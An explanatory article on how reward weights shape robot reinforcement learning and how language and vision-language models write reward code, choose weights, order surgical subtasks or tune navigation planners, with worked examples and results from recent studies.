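# Using language and vision-language models to set reward weights in robot reinforcement learning

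## What reward weights do in robot learning

Reinforcement learning trains a robot's controller by trial and error. The robot acts, a formula gives the result a score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the controller to make high scores more likely. Most robot tasks have several aims, such as making progress, staying off the walls and moving smoothly, so designers usually measure each aim separately, multiply each measurement by a number, called a reward weight, and add up the results. The weights determine how much of one aim the robot gives up to get more of another.

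Designers have mostly chosen reward weights by hand. More recently, researchers have used large language models, which read and write text, and vision-language models, which also take images, for parts of this work. These models usually help set the objective for a smaller, faster controller rather than steering the robot themselves.

### States, policies and returns

The state is the situation the robot is in at a given moment, and an action is what it does next. In *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, for example, de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024) trained a wheeled robot to drive around a person. Its state consists of the positions of the goal and the person, plus 30 distance readings from a laser scanner. Its action is a forward speed and a turning speed, which it chooses five times a second. The policy is the trained controller, normally a neural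 network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does.

An episode is one attempt at the task, from the start until the robot succeeds, fails or runs out of time. The return is the total reward over the episode. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so that

G = r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

where r(t) is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and this has a consequence that designers easily forget: a small reward on every step can outweigh a large one that comes once.

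Many algorithms train a second network alongside the policy, called the critic, which estimates the expected return from a state. When an action leads to a better outcome than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes that action more likely.

Two algorithms recur in this field. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO (proximal policy optimization) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO runs the current policy to collect fresh experience, makes several passes of updates on that batch, then collects a new one. It also removes the incentive to change the probability of any action by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, in one round of updates. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced SAC (soft actor-critic) in *Soft Actor-Critic*. SAC stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, and it adds a bonus for acting randomly, which keeps the robot exploring.

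PPO has long been the default algorithm for robots that train in simulation and then move to hardware, but SAC has recently caught up. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used a fast variant of SAC to train walking policies for two humanoid robots in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, much faster than PPO did.

### The reward as a weighted sum

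In its usual form the reward at each step is

r(t) = w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t) + … + wₙfₙ(t)

Each f is a reward term, one measured quantity such as distance gained or contact with a wall, and each w is the weight on that term. Penalties enter with a minus sign. Because the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, it equals w₁ times the episode's total of the first term, plus w₂ times the total of the second, and so on. A designer can therefore compare whole episodes by these totals.

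Suppose a robot can travel down a winding passage by a fast route or a careful one. On the fast route, it makes 100 units of progress and touches the wall 12 times. On the careful route, it makes 80 units and touches the wall twice. Progress has a weight of 1, and each contact subtracts w from the reward. Without discounting, the fast route returns 100 − 12w and the careful route returns 80 − 2w. These are equal at w = 2, so the fast route has the higher return when w is below 2 and the careful route does when w is above 2.

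The weight w sets how many units of progress offset one wall contact, so at w = 2 one contact cancels exactly two units. The robot takes the same fast route for every value from 0 up to 2 and switches abruptly to a careful route, which stays the same for all higher values. A designer who raises w from 1.9 to 2.1 will therefore change the robot's route, but raising it from 3 to 30 will have no effect.

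Weights matter where reward terms conflict, which may explain why reports disagree so much about how sensitive results are to them. *OmniRetarget* describes tuning humanoid rewards as tedious and fragile. By contrast, in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated human arm movements, weights on distance to the target could vary over three orders of magnitude with hardly any effect, as long as the reward contained no penalty for effort. When the reward included an effort penalty, the balance between distance and effort mattered, and too large an effort weight made the simulated arm fail the task.

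### Trade-offs that no weight can reach

A middle route that earns 90 units of progress with 8 contacts has a return of 90 − 8w. No value of w makes it the best of the three routes, because it beats the fast route only when w is above 2.5 and the careful route only when w is below about 1.67. A designer who finds the fast route's 12 contacts too many and the careful route's 80 units too slow may still see it as the sensible compromise.

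| Route | Progress | Contacts | Return at w = 1 | Return at w = 2 | Return at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 12 | 88 | 76 | 64 |
| Middle | 90 | 8 | 82 | 74 | 66 |
| Careful | 80 | 2 | 78 | 76 | 74 |

No value of w makes the middle route the best, because a weighted sum can only pick out points on the outer edge of the set. On a plot of progress against contacts, a straight line between the fast and careful routes passes through 7 contacts at 90 units of progress. The middle route has 8 contacts at that progress, which puts it on the worse side of the line. With 6 contacts, it would have been the best for every w between about 1.67 and 2.5.

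Switching from any of the three routes to another improves one measure but worsens the other. Researchers call such routes Pareto optimal, meaning that no available alternative improves one objective without making another worse. The set of all Pareto optimal choices is the Pareto front. Where the front bends inward, optimizing a weighted sum of the objectives misses the choices there, whatever the weights.

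Training agents on a weighted sum of objectives can miss most of the Pareto-optimal solutions. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this approach on a standard toy problem in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the number of moves needed to reach it. The problem has 10 Pareto-optimal solutions. They trained a separate agent for each of 11 evenly spaced weight settings, and together the agents found 2 of the 10, the nearest treasure and the farthest. A different algorithm, which keeps the objectives separate and learns many solutions at once, found 9.

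*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically that weighted sums can miss optimal trade-offs when policies are deterministic, but cover all of them when policies may act at random. In the passage example, a robot that tosses a coin at the start to choose between the fast and careful routes averages 90 units of progress and 7 contacts. This beats the middle route, so the middle route is no longer Pareto optimal and the weighted sum does not miss an optimal trade-off by skipping it.

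A good average doesn't help if the designer of a physical robot cannot accept more than 8 contacts in any one run, because half of the coin-tossing robot's runs still hit the wall 12 times. The weight also doesn't control how often the robot takes each route. At w = 2, a fair coin, a loaded coin and either route alone all have the same return. Qiu and colleagues also point out this lack of control. Designers often remove the randomness before deployment. Haarnoja and colleagues report that SAC policies usually score better when the robot takes the average action instead of sampling one.

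Other ways of combining terms can select the middle route. The best known is Chebyshev scalarisation, which *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes as a response to this limit. It takes the best value reached on each term separately, here 100 units and 2 contacts, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from those values. With a weight of 1 on progress and 2 on contacts, the largest shortfall is 20 for the fast route (ten extra contacts, times 2), 20 for the careful route and 12 for the middle route, so the method selects the middle route.

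In practice the gain is less reliable. Chebyshev scalarisation found only 3 of the 10 solutions in Shah and Jeewa's submarine problem, and on a second problem, with three objectives, it found fewer solutions than the plain weighted sum did. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how attempts to build several non-linear combinations into PPO failed, one of them because the training signal became too noisy for PPO's limit on updates to control. The weighted sum remains the normal choice, partly because it is simple and works with ordinary algorithms unchanged. When a designer cannot get a particular compromise from it, the cause may be the form of the reward or the weights chosen.

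### Units and scales

A weight has meaning only relative to the unit of the term it multiplies. Suppose the passage example measures progress in centimetres and the designer has chosen w = 5, which makes the robot take the careful route. A colleague then changes the software to report millimetres and leaves the weights alone. The fast route now scores 1,000 for progress and the careful route 800, while each contact still subtracts 5. The returns are 940 and 790, so the robot takes the fast route. The change of unit has raised the effective weight on progress tenfold, and the two routes are now equal at w = 20 instead of w = 2.

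Weights alone don't show which reward terms matter most, because the terms can differ in scale. A weight of 100 on a term that rarely exceeds 0.01 matters less than a weight of 2 on a term that is usually near 1. To compare priorities by weight, the terms must first be put on a common scale, for instance by dividing each one by its typical or largest value.

De Heuvel and colleagues do this for the part of their reward that users can adjust. That part has three terms: keeping away from the person, reaching the goal quickly, and imitating a demonstrated path. Each ranges from −10 to 0 at every step. The terms that users cannot adjust are outside this scheme and have fixed weights. Progress adds 125 per metre and a collision subtracts 1,000, so one collision cancels the reward for eight metres of progress.

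Reward terms with the same range per step can still add up to different totals. The time penalty in that robot's reward is 10 on every step, but the penalty for crowding the person applies only within two metres. At full weight, the time penalty adds up to as much as one collision penalty in 100 steps, or 20 seconds of driving. Anyone who sets the weights, human or machine, needs to know how often each term applies as well as how large it gets.

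Multiplying every weight by the same positive number preserves the trade-offs between reward terms, and in ordinary reinforcement learning it does not change the best policy. In SAC it does, because the bonus for randomness is not scaled with the weights. In the original version of SAC, weights of 1 and 5 are therefore not interchangeable with weights of 10 and 50. Haarnoja and colleagues found that with rewards too small the policy acted almost at random, and with rewards too large it stopped exploring early and settled on poor behaviour. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents a later version that adjusts the size of the bonus automatically, which largely removes the problem.

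### Why tuning by hand is slow

Real rewards have more than two terms. Seo and colleagues report that rewards for humanoid robots have traditionally had 20 or more, and the terms interact. *Learning a High-quality Robotic Wiping Policy Using Systematic Reward Analysis* (Liu, Kang and Ha, 2025) shows how narrow the workable range can be. Its robot earns a reward at each step for pressing on the surface with the right force, and another reward for finishing. If the finishing reward is too small, the robot earns the most by wiping forever, and if it is too large, by rushing through a sloppy wipe.

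Suppose, in their formulas, that γ is 0.99, a good wipe earns 1 per step and takes 20 steps, and a sloppy wipe earns 0.5 per step and takes 10. The finishing reward must then be above 99 to make finishing worthwhile and below about 160 to make the good wipe worth more than the sloppy one. If the sloppy wipe earns 0.9 per step, the upper limit falls to about 111, and the range of workable finishing rewards shrinks to nothing as the sloppy wipe's reward per step approaches 1. Liu and colleagues concluded that this plain form of the reward could not work for their task and changed it before tuning any weights.

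Few designers work such limits out in advance. Most try some weights, train a policy, watch what it does and try again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight driving studies whose researchers described their process. All eight teams had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms until the result was satisfactory.

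The process is slow because the only full test of a set of weights is a training run, and results vary with the random starting point, or seed, so a fair test needs several runs. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander to match an expert's preferences. To keep the sessions short, they left out training, so participants could see at once whether their weights gave higher returns to the landings the expert preferred. Participants who were shown only the returns changed the weights 50 times on average. If each change had required a 15-minute training run, the time Seo and colleagues need for a humanoid, the tuning would have taken 12.5 hours with one seed and more than 60 with five.

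Despite their effort, their final weights were poor. Policies trained on them landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. A second group also saw a single score for how well their weights agreed with the expert, and their policies landed in 63% of attempts. The groups had five and six members, and results varied widely within each, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap still suggests that people need better feedback as well as more trials.

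Booth and colleagues found more basic errors when they asked 30 experts to write rewards for an agent that has to find food and water in a small grid world. Of the experts, 53% wrote rewards whose best policy was not the intended one. They tended to judge how good each situation was by itself, whereas the algorithm adds the rewards up over time. The study also found that 68% had fitted their reward to the algorithm or settings they were using. Weights that work with PPO may need retuning for SAC.

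One way to reduce tuning is to use fewer reward terms, which leaves fewer weights to get wrong. Seo and colleagues trained their walking robots with fewer than ten terms. *OmniRetarget* (2025) could use just five for humanoids that imitate recorded motions because the recordings were clean enough to make corrective terms unnecessary. Even with fewer terms, designers still have to decide how much speed to give up to avoid a wall contact.

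### What a large model can set

That last question is about priorities, which people usually state in words, such as "go gently here", "hurry up" or "keep away from the patient's tissue". Turning those words into numbers takes some knowledge of the task and some judgement about what the robot is doing wrong, and large models have some of both. In the wiping study, a vision-language model looks at replays of the partly trained policy, and a language model proposes new weights. The models replace the designer's judgement between or during training runs, but the policy still has to be trained.

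Researchers in this field use large models in four ways. The first is to write the reward terms, usually as code, from a description of the robot and its task. In the passage example, this means choosing to measure progress and wall contacts. The choice of terms limits every later step. If the reward counts contacts but ignores their force, no weight will make the robot prefer a light brush to a hard blow. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), in which a language model wrote rewards for a racing game, tests whether adjusting the weights alone could repair weak rewards. It helped in one case and was not enough in another.

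A large model can also keep the reward terms fixed and choose their weights, such as the value of w. New weights change an ordinary policy's behavior only through more training.

A more limited job for the large model is to recognise the current phase of the task. A surgical robot, for example, may need to favour progress while it advances and caution while it turns at a branch. The designer sets the weights for each phase beforehand, and the model identifies the phase from the camera image. Because the model doesn't choose the weights, its mistakes are limited to selecting the wrong phase from a list that a person has checked.

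The last job is to supply a preference vector, a list of weights that the policy receives as input along with its sensor readings. De Heuvel and colleagues trained their navigation policy this way, so a user can ask for more distance or more speed and the robot changes its behaviour at once, without retraining. A person sets the vector in their system, though a large model can do this instead. The vector looks like ordinary reward weights, but it works only on a policy trained with many different vectors.

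## Dividing the work between a large model and a fast controller

In all four of these jobs, the large model sets something and a smaller controller moves the robot, mainly because the large model is too slow to control the motion itself. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026), a survey of robots that move among people, puts the delay of a vision-language model at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds. A robot near people needs to update its motion at least about ten times a second.

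Even a short delay can lower success when things around the robot move. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added controlled delays to models that handle moving objects in simulation. With targets moving at 10 centimetres a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. Part of the loss comes from acting on old images. If the robot carries out five 50-millisecond actions from each of the model's answers, it acts on images that are on average 100 milliseconds old. The delay doubles that to 200 milliseconds, in which time the target moves two centimetres. The rest comes from pauses, because a robot that waits for each answer keeps stopping mid-task.

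Some large models do drive the motors. Vision-language-action models are vision-language models with an extra part that outputs movements, and they have become fast. *IMLE-VLA* (2026) reports 15 answers a second for a standard model on one graphics card and 55 for a modified version. These models usually answer without reasoning in writing first. When *DualCoT-VLA* (2026) compared versions of one model, step-by-step written reasoning raised the running time of its vision-language part from 54 to 3,156 milliseconds. A controller running at ten steps a second would take more than 30 steps before such an answer arrived. The paper's own method reasons in parallel instead of word by word and adds only about 4 milliseconds, so this delay may shrink.

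The things a large model is good at judging change slowly. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the meaning of a scene, such as which objects are present and what the task requires, changes about once a second, while control needs 20 to 50 updates a second. It describes Helix, a humanoid robot system, as running a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model 7 to 9 times a second and a policy about a hundredth of that size 200 times a second.

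The fast controller has to learn to work with old information. In Yang and colleagues' system, a policy trained at the same refresh rate it later ran at succeeded in 97.5% of attempts. A policy trained only on fresh information succeeded in 61.4% when the large model updated its output every two seconds. Training on information of varying age raised success to 95.5%.

The other reason for dividing the work is that a large model's errors are hard to bound. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, keep their models out of the control loop partly because they can produce plausible output that is false or physically impossible. A small learned policy can fail too, and designers can rarely prove that it won't, but it takes little enough compute that they can test it over thousands of simulated episodes. Designers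 can also restrict the large model's output. A model that can only pick a weight between 0 and 1 may make the robot too hasty, but it cannot command a particular movement.

### Ways to connect them

| What the large model supplies | When it runs | What it can change during a run | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward, or its weights | During training only | Nothing | Each change needs more training |
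| A preference vector for the policy | Every so often while the robot runs | The balance between reward terms | The policy must train on many vectors, and the current one may be out of date |
| Subgoals | Whenever the robot needs a new one | What the robot works on next | A capable controller carries out a wrong choice just as well as a right one |
| Parameters of a classical planner | Up to a few times a second | Speed limits, safety margins and cost weights | The planner keeps its own weaknesses |
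| An embedding of text or images | Once, at the start of an episode | Nothing after the start | The numbers have no readable meaning and do not follow later events |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes to represent a text or an image. A classical planner is a hand-written program that searches for a good short movement, checks it against a map or the sensor readings, and repeats the process many times a second.

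If the large model runs only during training, it can be slow, and the finished robot does not need it. Its mistakes can still end up in the policy, but designers can look for them before the robot is deployed. If the model stays connected while the robot operates, the robot can respond to new instructions and situations, but new mistakes by the model can also affect what the robot does.

### Why new weights leave a finished policy unchanged

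Ordinary training with weights w₁ to wₙ looks for the policy π(a|s) that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ (w₁f₁(t) + … + wₙfₙ(t)) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and E is the average over episodes. The weights determine which policy is best, but the policy does not take them as input. After training, the robot computes its actions from the state alone and no longer needs the reward.

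In the passage example, a policy trained with w = 1 takes the fast route. If someone then changes w to 3 in the reward code, the robot still takes the fast route.

A policy of the form π(a|s, λ) takes a preference vector λ as input along with the state s. During training, the designer varies λ and uses its numbers as the reward weights, so the policy learns how to act for each weighting. If it trains on contact weights from 0 to 5 in the passage, it can learn to take the fast route for weights below 2 and the careful route for weights above 2. Changing the input weight from 1 to 3 then changes the route without retraining. The policy still can't learn to take the middle route, because each vector defines a weighted sum.

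This flexibility makes training harder, since one network has to learn many behaviours and can forget those for reward weights it has not trained on recently. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced an early network of this kind. To counter forgetting, it trained the network on each stored experience twice, once with the current reward weights and once with a randomly chosen earlier set.

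The vector also covers only the terms that the designer included. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) loosens this limit by letting people name, in their own words, the qualities they care about, but the policy still has to train on those qualities. There is also no reason to trust a policy when its vector is far outside the range it trained on.

Classical planners respond to new weights without any such training. In Cai and colleagues' scheme, the planner minimises a weighted sum of costs for missing the goal, coming near obstacles, behaving unsociably and so on. It carries out the first movement of the best plan, then solves the problem again. New weights from a vision-language model therefore take effect at the next cycle, and the planner reuses the latest ones until more arrive. The scheme treats minimum distances to people and obstacles as hard limits outside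 the weighted sum, so bad weights can produce rude or slow driving but cannot make the planner choose a path that it predicts will break those limits.

### When the policy cannot see why the reward changed

Weights that change within an episode can cause trouble even while training is still going on. Suppose a vision-language model watches a surgical robot train. It sets the weight on progress to 1 when the instrument should advance and to 0 when it should withdraw, but the policy receives only the state. If each case applies in half of the visits to some state, the average reward for an action there is

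½(1 × progress − risk) + ½(0 × progress − risk) = 0.5 × progress − risk

If the weight on progress is 0 or 1 equally often and the policy cannot see it, the policy learns as if the weight were always 0.5. Suppose pushing forward gains 10 units of progress with a risk penalty of 4, and waiting scores 0. Pushing then scores 6 when the weight is 1 and −4 when it is 0. A policy that could see the weight would push in the first case and wait in the second, averaging 3. A policy that cannot see it must act the same way in both cases, and because pushing averages 1, it always pushes, even when the instrument should withdraw. If the risk penalty is 6, pushing averages −1, so the policy always waits, even when the way ahead is clear.

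More generally, if z is the hidden context, such as the phase of the task, the effective weight in state s is

w̄(s) = Σ p(z|s) w(z)

where p(z|s) is the share of visits to s in which z applies. The problem disappears when the state reveals the context. If the robot needs to turn only at branches and its sensors show the branches, π(a|s) can learn to turn there. A policy with a memory of recent observations may also be able to work out the context.

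*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) draws the same distinction between a context-aware policy π(a|s, z) and a context-independent policy π(a|s). In *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs*, Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues (2021) studied a related problem in which one of several reward functions applies throughout an episode and the learner is not told which. They found that existing algorithms were not enough even when there were only two possible reward functions. A learner in that setting can at least use the rewards it receives as clues to which function applies, but a deployed robot normally receives no rewards.

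In *Vision-Language Procedural Reasoning for Context-Aware Reward Modeling of Robotic Endovascular Guidewire Navigation*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a surgical system in which the phase of the procedure changes the reward weights. For example, progress has a weight of 0 during withdrawal. The policy does not receive the phase.

The direct fix is to give the policy the phase or the reward weights as an input. Giving them only to the critic makes training less noisy, but the policy still cannot tell the cases apart. If the policy uses this input, either the large model or a faster program that imitates the model has to supply it while the robot runs.

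### Choosing the order of work

A large model can also change what the policy sees instead of changing the reward. Zargarzadeh, Mirzaei and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Decision to Action in Surgical Autonomy* for a simulated surgical robot that suctions pools of blood. OpenAI's GPT-4V receives an image with a box around each pool and a prompt that mentions clots and active bleeding. It returns an order for removing the pools, with reasons. Software then hides every pool except the current target from the learned policy that moves the suction tool, so the policy doesn't need to know the plan.

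The policy's reward at each step is

r = particles of blood removed + 5 × (1 if no blood is left, otherwise 0) − 0.02 × size of the movement

These weights stay fixed. Zargarzadeh and colleagues describe the 5 as a high value that prioritizes clearing all the blood. But each scene starts with 4,000 particles, so if the counts enter the formula unscaled, finishing adds only as much reward as removing five more particles.

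The study compared GPT-4V's order for clearing pools of blood with a random order and with the policy working alone with every pool visible, in 400 simulated scenes. In scenes where one pool was bleeding, clearing that pool took an average of 128 steps (about 2.6 simulated seconds) with GPT-4V's order, 363 with the random order, and 390 with the policy alone. Removing 95% of the blood took about as long with GPT-4V (523 steps) as with the policy alone (514).

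Clots were harder to handle. GPT-4V tended to start with the pool that contained the clot, perhaps because it seemed the most complicated, and removing half the blood took 239 steps, compared with 166 for the policy alone. The researchers then added a guideline to the prompt to deal with bleeding first, then go by size, and leave the clot until last. This reduced the time to remove half the blood to 151 steps, but removing 95% still took longer than with the policy alone (553 steps compared with 466).

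A programmer could write that guideline as a few lines of code, but the study did not test such a program. Zargarzadeh and colleagues argue that fixed rules cannot handle details nobody listed in advance. They gave GPT-4V 10 images in which a surgical tool, not mentioned in the prompt, was near one of the pools. The model detected the tool in 8 images and accounted for it when ordering the pools. This is an advantage over a fixed rule, but 10 images are too few to measure it well.

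GPT-4V also made the system run slower than real time. If a surgeon had to wait a few seconds for the order, the delay would cancel much of the five seconds gained on the bleeding pool. Newer models answer faster, and a robot could start on the largest pool while it waits.

The group has since moved to physical hardware. In *Enhanced reasoning and task planning for surgical autonomy* (Zargarzadeh, Okanlawon and colleagues, 2026), a language model planned training exercises, such as moving pegs, on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot used in research. The model did better on complex tasks after solving simpler versions of them.

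### One query per episode

Muppidi and Radfar (2025), in *Medical Vision Language Models as Policies for Robotic Surgery*, avoided most of the delay by querying the large model only once. Med-Flamingo, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters and medical training, receives the first camera image and a description of the task. It produces an embedding m, which stays the same for the whole episode. At every step a smaller image network produces features o(t) from the current camera image, and the policy and critic receive both:

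s(t) = [m; o(t)]

PPO trains the policy while Med-Flamingo, the vision-language model, stays unchanged. The policy chooses the movements, although the paper's title suggests that the vision-language model does. Med-Flamingo's embedding takes the same place in the policy as a preference vector, but a user can't adjust it because no number in it stands for speed or caution.

The study compared Med-Flamingo with OpenFlamingo, a general-purpose model of the same design, on five simulated exercises in keyhole surgery. The table gives the success rate of the best policy for each method.

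| Task | PPO with camera only | With OpenFlamingo | With Med-Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting marked ropes | 23% | 68% | 82% |
| Moving soft tissue | 40% | 48% | 71% |
| Pushing marked spheres aside | 7% | 77% | 85% |
| Threading a rope through eyelets | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Placing a soft ring on a peg | 26% | 62% | 80% |

The general-purpose model already produced most of the gain over plain PPO in four of the five tasks. Medical training added 8 to 23 percentage points.

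It is less clear why one embedding helps so much. In the rope task, the simulator marks a new rope after every cut. An embedding of the first image cannot show which ropes will come later, so the smaller image network has to find them. The embedding may contain useful knowledge of the task, or it may describe the starting scene better than the smaller network does. A run with a meaningless embedding of the same size would help separate these explanations, but Muppidi and Radfar report no such test. They say more work is needed to isolate what each part contributes, and they suggest updating the embedding during the episode.

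### Setting a planner's parameters

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *APPLV*, kept a classical planner in charge of a wheeled robot and used a vision-language model to adjust it. The planner computes

a = f(x; φ)

where x contains the sensor readings and the goal, and φ contains settings such as speed limits, cost weights and the safety margin around obstacles. The model is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. It looks at a map-like picture of the robot's surroundings, with obstacles in red and the planned path in blue. An added output network turns its internal features directly into numbers for φ, so it does not have to write an answer. One prediction takes 0.27 to 0.47 seconds, depending on the graphics card, and the planner keeps driving with the previous settings in the meantime.

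Lu and colleagues first trained the model to copy settings from an expert's rules and from an earlier learned system, using about 30,000 examples for each planner. They then improved it with reinforcement learning, where its actions were the planner's settings. They tested four planners on 300 new simulated obstacle courses and on two physical courses, with three runs on each physical course.

| Planner | Expert's rules, simulated | APPLV, simulated | Expert's rules, physical | APPLV, physical |
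|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 82.5% | 87.2% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| TEB | 86.6% | 90.3% | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| MPPI | 84.5% | 89.7% | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| DDP | 89.5% | 94.3% | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Results varied far more between planners in physical tests than in simulation. Lu and colleagues attribute the failures of DWA and TEB to their dependence on an obstacle map, which small errors in the robot's estimated position can distort. MPPI and DDP work mainly from laser readings. Better settings did little to improve the weaker planners, though six runs per planner can establish only large differences.

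Pretraining on images and text helped with three of the planners. With those, the copied-settings version of APPLV did better than a network of similar size trained from scratch on the same examples. With TEB, the two did about equally well (90.0% for APPLV and 90.3% for the other network). GPT-4o, with no special training, did surprisingly well in simulation, reaching 92.5% with DDP, but it was too slow for the physical tests.

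The classical planner did not prevent every collision, although Lu and colleagues present it as a source of safety. With the TEB planner, reinforcement learning barely changed the success rate (90.0% to 90.3%), but timeouts fell from 9.2% to 0.7% of runs and collisions rose from 0.8% to 8.9%. The reward for this stage was a sum of terms for progress, collisions, time and distance from obstacles. A designer who considers collisions worse than timeouts would need to give collisions more weight in that sum or keep the version from before reinforcement learning.

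## Having a language model write the reward terms

A reward like APPLV's takes only a few lines of code. Language models are good at writing code, so researchers now have them write reward terms and initial weights. The researchers then train a policy with that reward and ask the model for a better version. They supply a description of the task, a simulator and usually a way to score the trained robot.

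### From templates to whole programs

At first, people still wrote most of the reward. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to fill in a reward template from a description of the motion. A motion optimiser then computed the robot's movements without training a policy. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had a language model write reward code from the user's instructions and the simulator's source code, then revise it after people commented on what the robot did.

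*Eureka* (2023), by Ma, Liang and colleagues, automated the revisions as well. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) recount in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* that Eureka's rewards did better than expert-written ones on most of its tasks. Most later systems use some version of its loop:

1. A language model receives the task, the environment code and instructions about the format.
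2. It writes several candidate reward programs, 16 in Eureka's original setup.
3. A training algorithm, usually PPO, trains a policy on each candidate.
4. A separate success score ranks the policies.
5. The best program goes back to the model with statistics from its training, and the model writes the next batch.

Eureka's original setup repeats this five times, so one task takes 80 training runs. The aim is to find the reward program R that maximises

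F(π_R)

where π_R is the policy that training produces from R, and F is the success score. Huang, Chang and colleagues give examples of F in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024). For a running robot, it is the distance gained at each step. For a robot hand that turns an object, it is how many times in a row the hand reaches the target orientation.

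Training on F directly often fails because the robot gets no reward until it succeeds. On the object-turning task, policies trained on F alone scored 0.06, compared with 6.00 for policies trained on an expert's reward.

### What the model sees

Huang and colleagues used a prompt that closely follows Eureka's approach. They told the model to write a Python function that returns the total reward and, separately, the value of each term. The function may use only variables that exist in the environment code, because an invented variable would crash the training run.

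The prompt also suggests putting terms through an exponential such as exp(−error/T), which equals 1 when the error is zero and about 0.37 when the error equals T. The temperature, T, sets how close the robot must get before the term is worth much. Each term needs its own temperature, so the model has to choose temperatures as well as weights.

Other systems show the language model less code. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives it only the code that defines the robot's observations, and Cardenoso and Caarls give it none.

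After training, the model receives the best reward program and the values of each term at regular points in the run, along with the success score and episode length. Huang and colleagues explain in the prompt how the model should interpret these numbers. If success stays near zero, it should rewrite the whole reward. If a term hardly changes, training cannot improve it as written, so the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If a term is much larger than the others, the model should rescale it to a similar range.

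### A reward program and a revision

Huang and colleagues print one of the reward programs that their system kept, for turning an object to a target orientation. Shortened and with simpler names, it is:

```
aligned      = exp(−turn_error / 0.1)
spin_penalty = exp(−spin_speed / 0.1)
improvement  = exp(−turn_error / 0.1)

reward = 4.0 × aligned − 2.0 × spin_penalty + 2.0 × improvement
```

Here turn_error is zero when the object matches the target, and spin_speed is how fast the object turns. The program worked well, with the success score rising from 0 to about 21.6 during training, but two of its three terms don't do what their names suggest.

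The improvement term has the same formula as the aligned term, so it does not reward improvement, and the two add up to 6 × aligned. The spin penalty works backwards. It equals 1 when the object is still and is close to 0 when the object turns, so the robot loses 2 points a step for holding it still. That may help when the task is to turn objects.

The training statistics give both problems away. The two alignment terms have the same minimum, mean and maximum, and the spin penalty averages 0.01. The following revision is an illustration, not taken from the paper, of what the prompt's guidelines could lead to:

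```
near = exp(−turn_error / 0.1)
far  = exp(−turn_error / 1.0)

reward = 4.0 × near + 2.0 × far
```

The spin penalty is removed because it was almost always zero. The duplicate term gets a higher temperature, so the robot receives a useful signal when the object is farther from its target. When the object is 57 degrees from its target, this new far term is worth 0.55, compared with only 0.002 for the original alignment term.

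Huang and colleagues also report how the best reward changed over five rounds for a robot learning to move forward. The table gives the weight on each term.

| Term | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Staying upright | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Progress | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Torso height | none | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
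| Angular velocity penalty | none | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +1.0 |

They explain the added terms as a way to get balance and stability as well as speed. The weights alone don't show how priorities changed, because the model can rewrite a term's formula along with its weight. For instance, the plus sign on the last penalty probably means the term itself had become negative.

### Getting the reward onto a real robot

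A reward that does well in simulation can be unsafe on hardware, because overworking the motors may have no consequence in the simulator. Ma, Liang and colleagues addressed this in *DrEureka* (2024) by adding a safety instruction to Eureka's prompt that asks for reward terms that keep the motion stable and smooth. They preferred this to adding a safety penalty afterwards, since a penalty that is too large relative to the other terms can make the robot overly cautious.

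DrEureka also varies the simulator's physics during training, so that the policy can tolerate differences between the simulation and the real world. It first changes one property at a time, such as friction, to find the range in which a trained policy still succeeds. The language model then uses those ranges as a guide to choose which properties to vary and by how much. When Ma and colleagues left out the ranges, 15 of 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously on the real robot.

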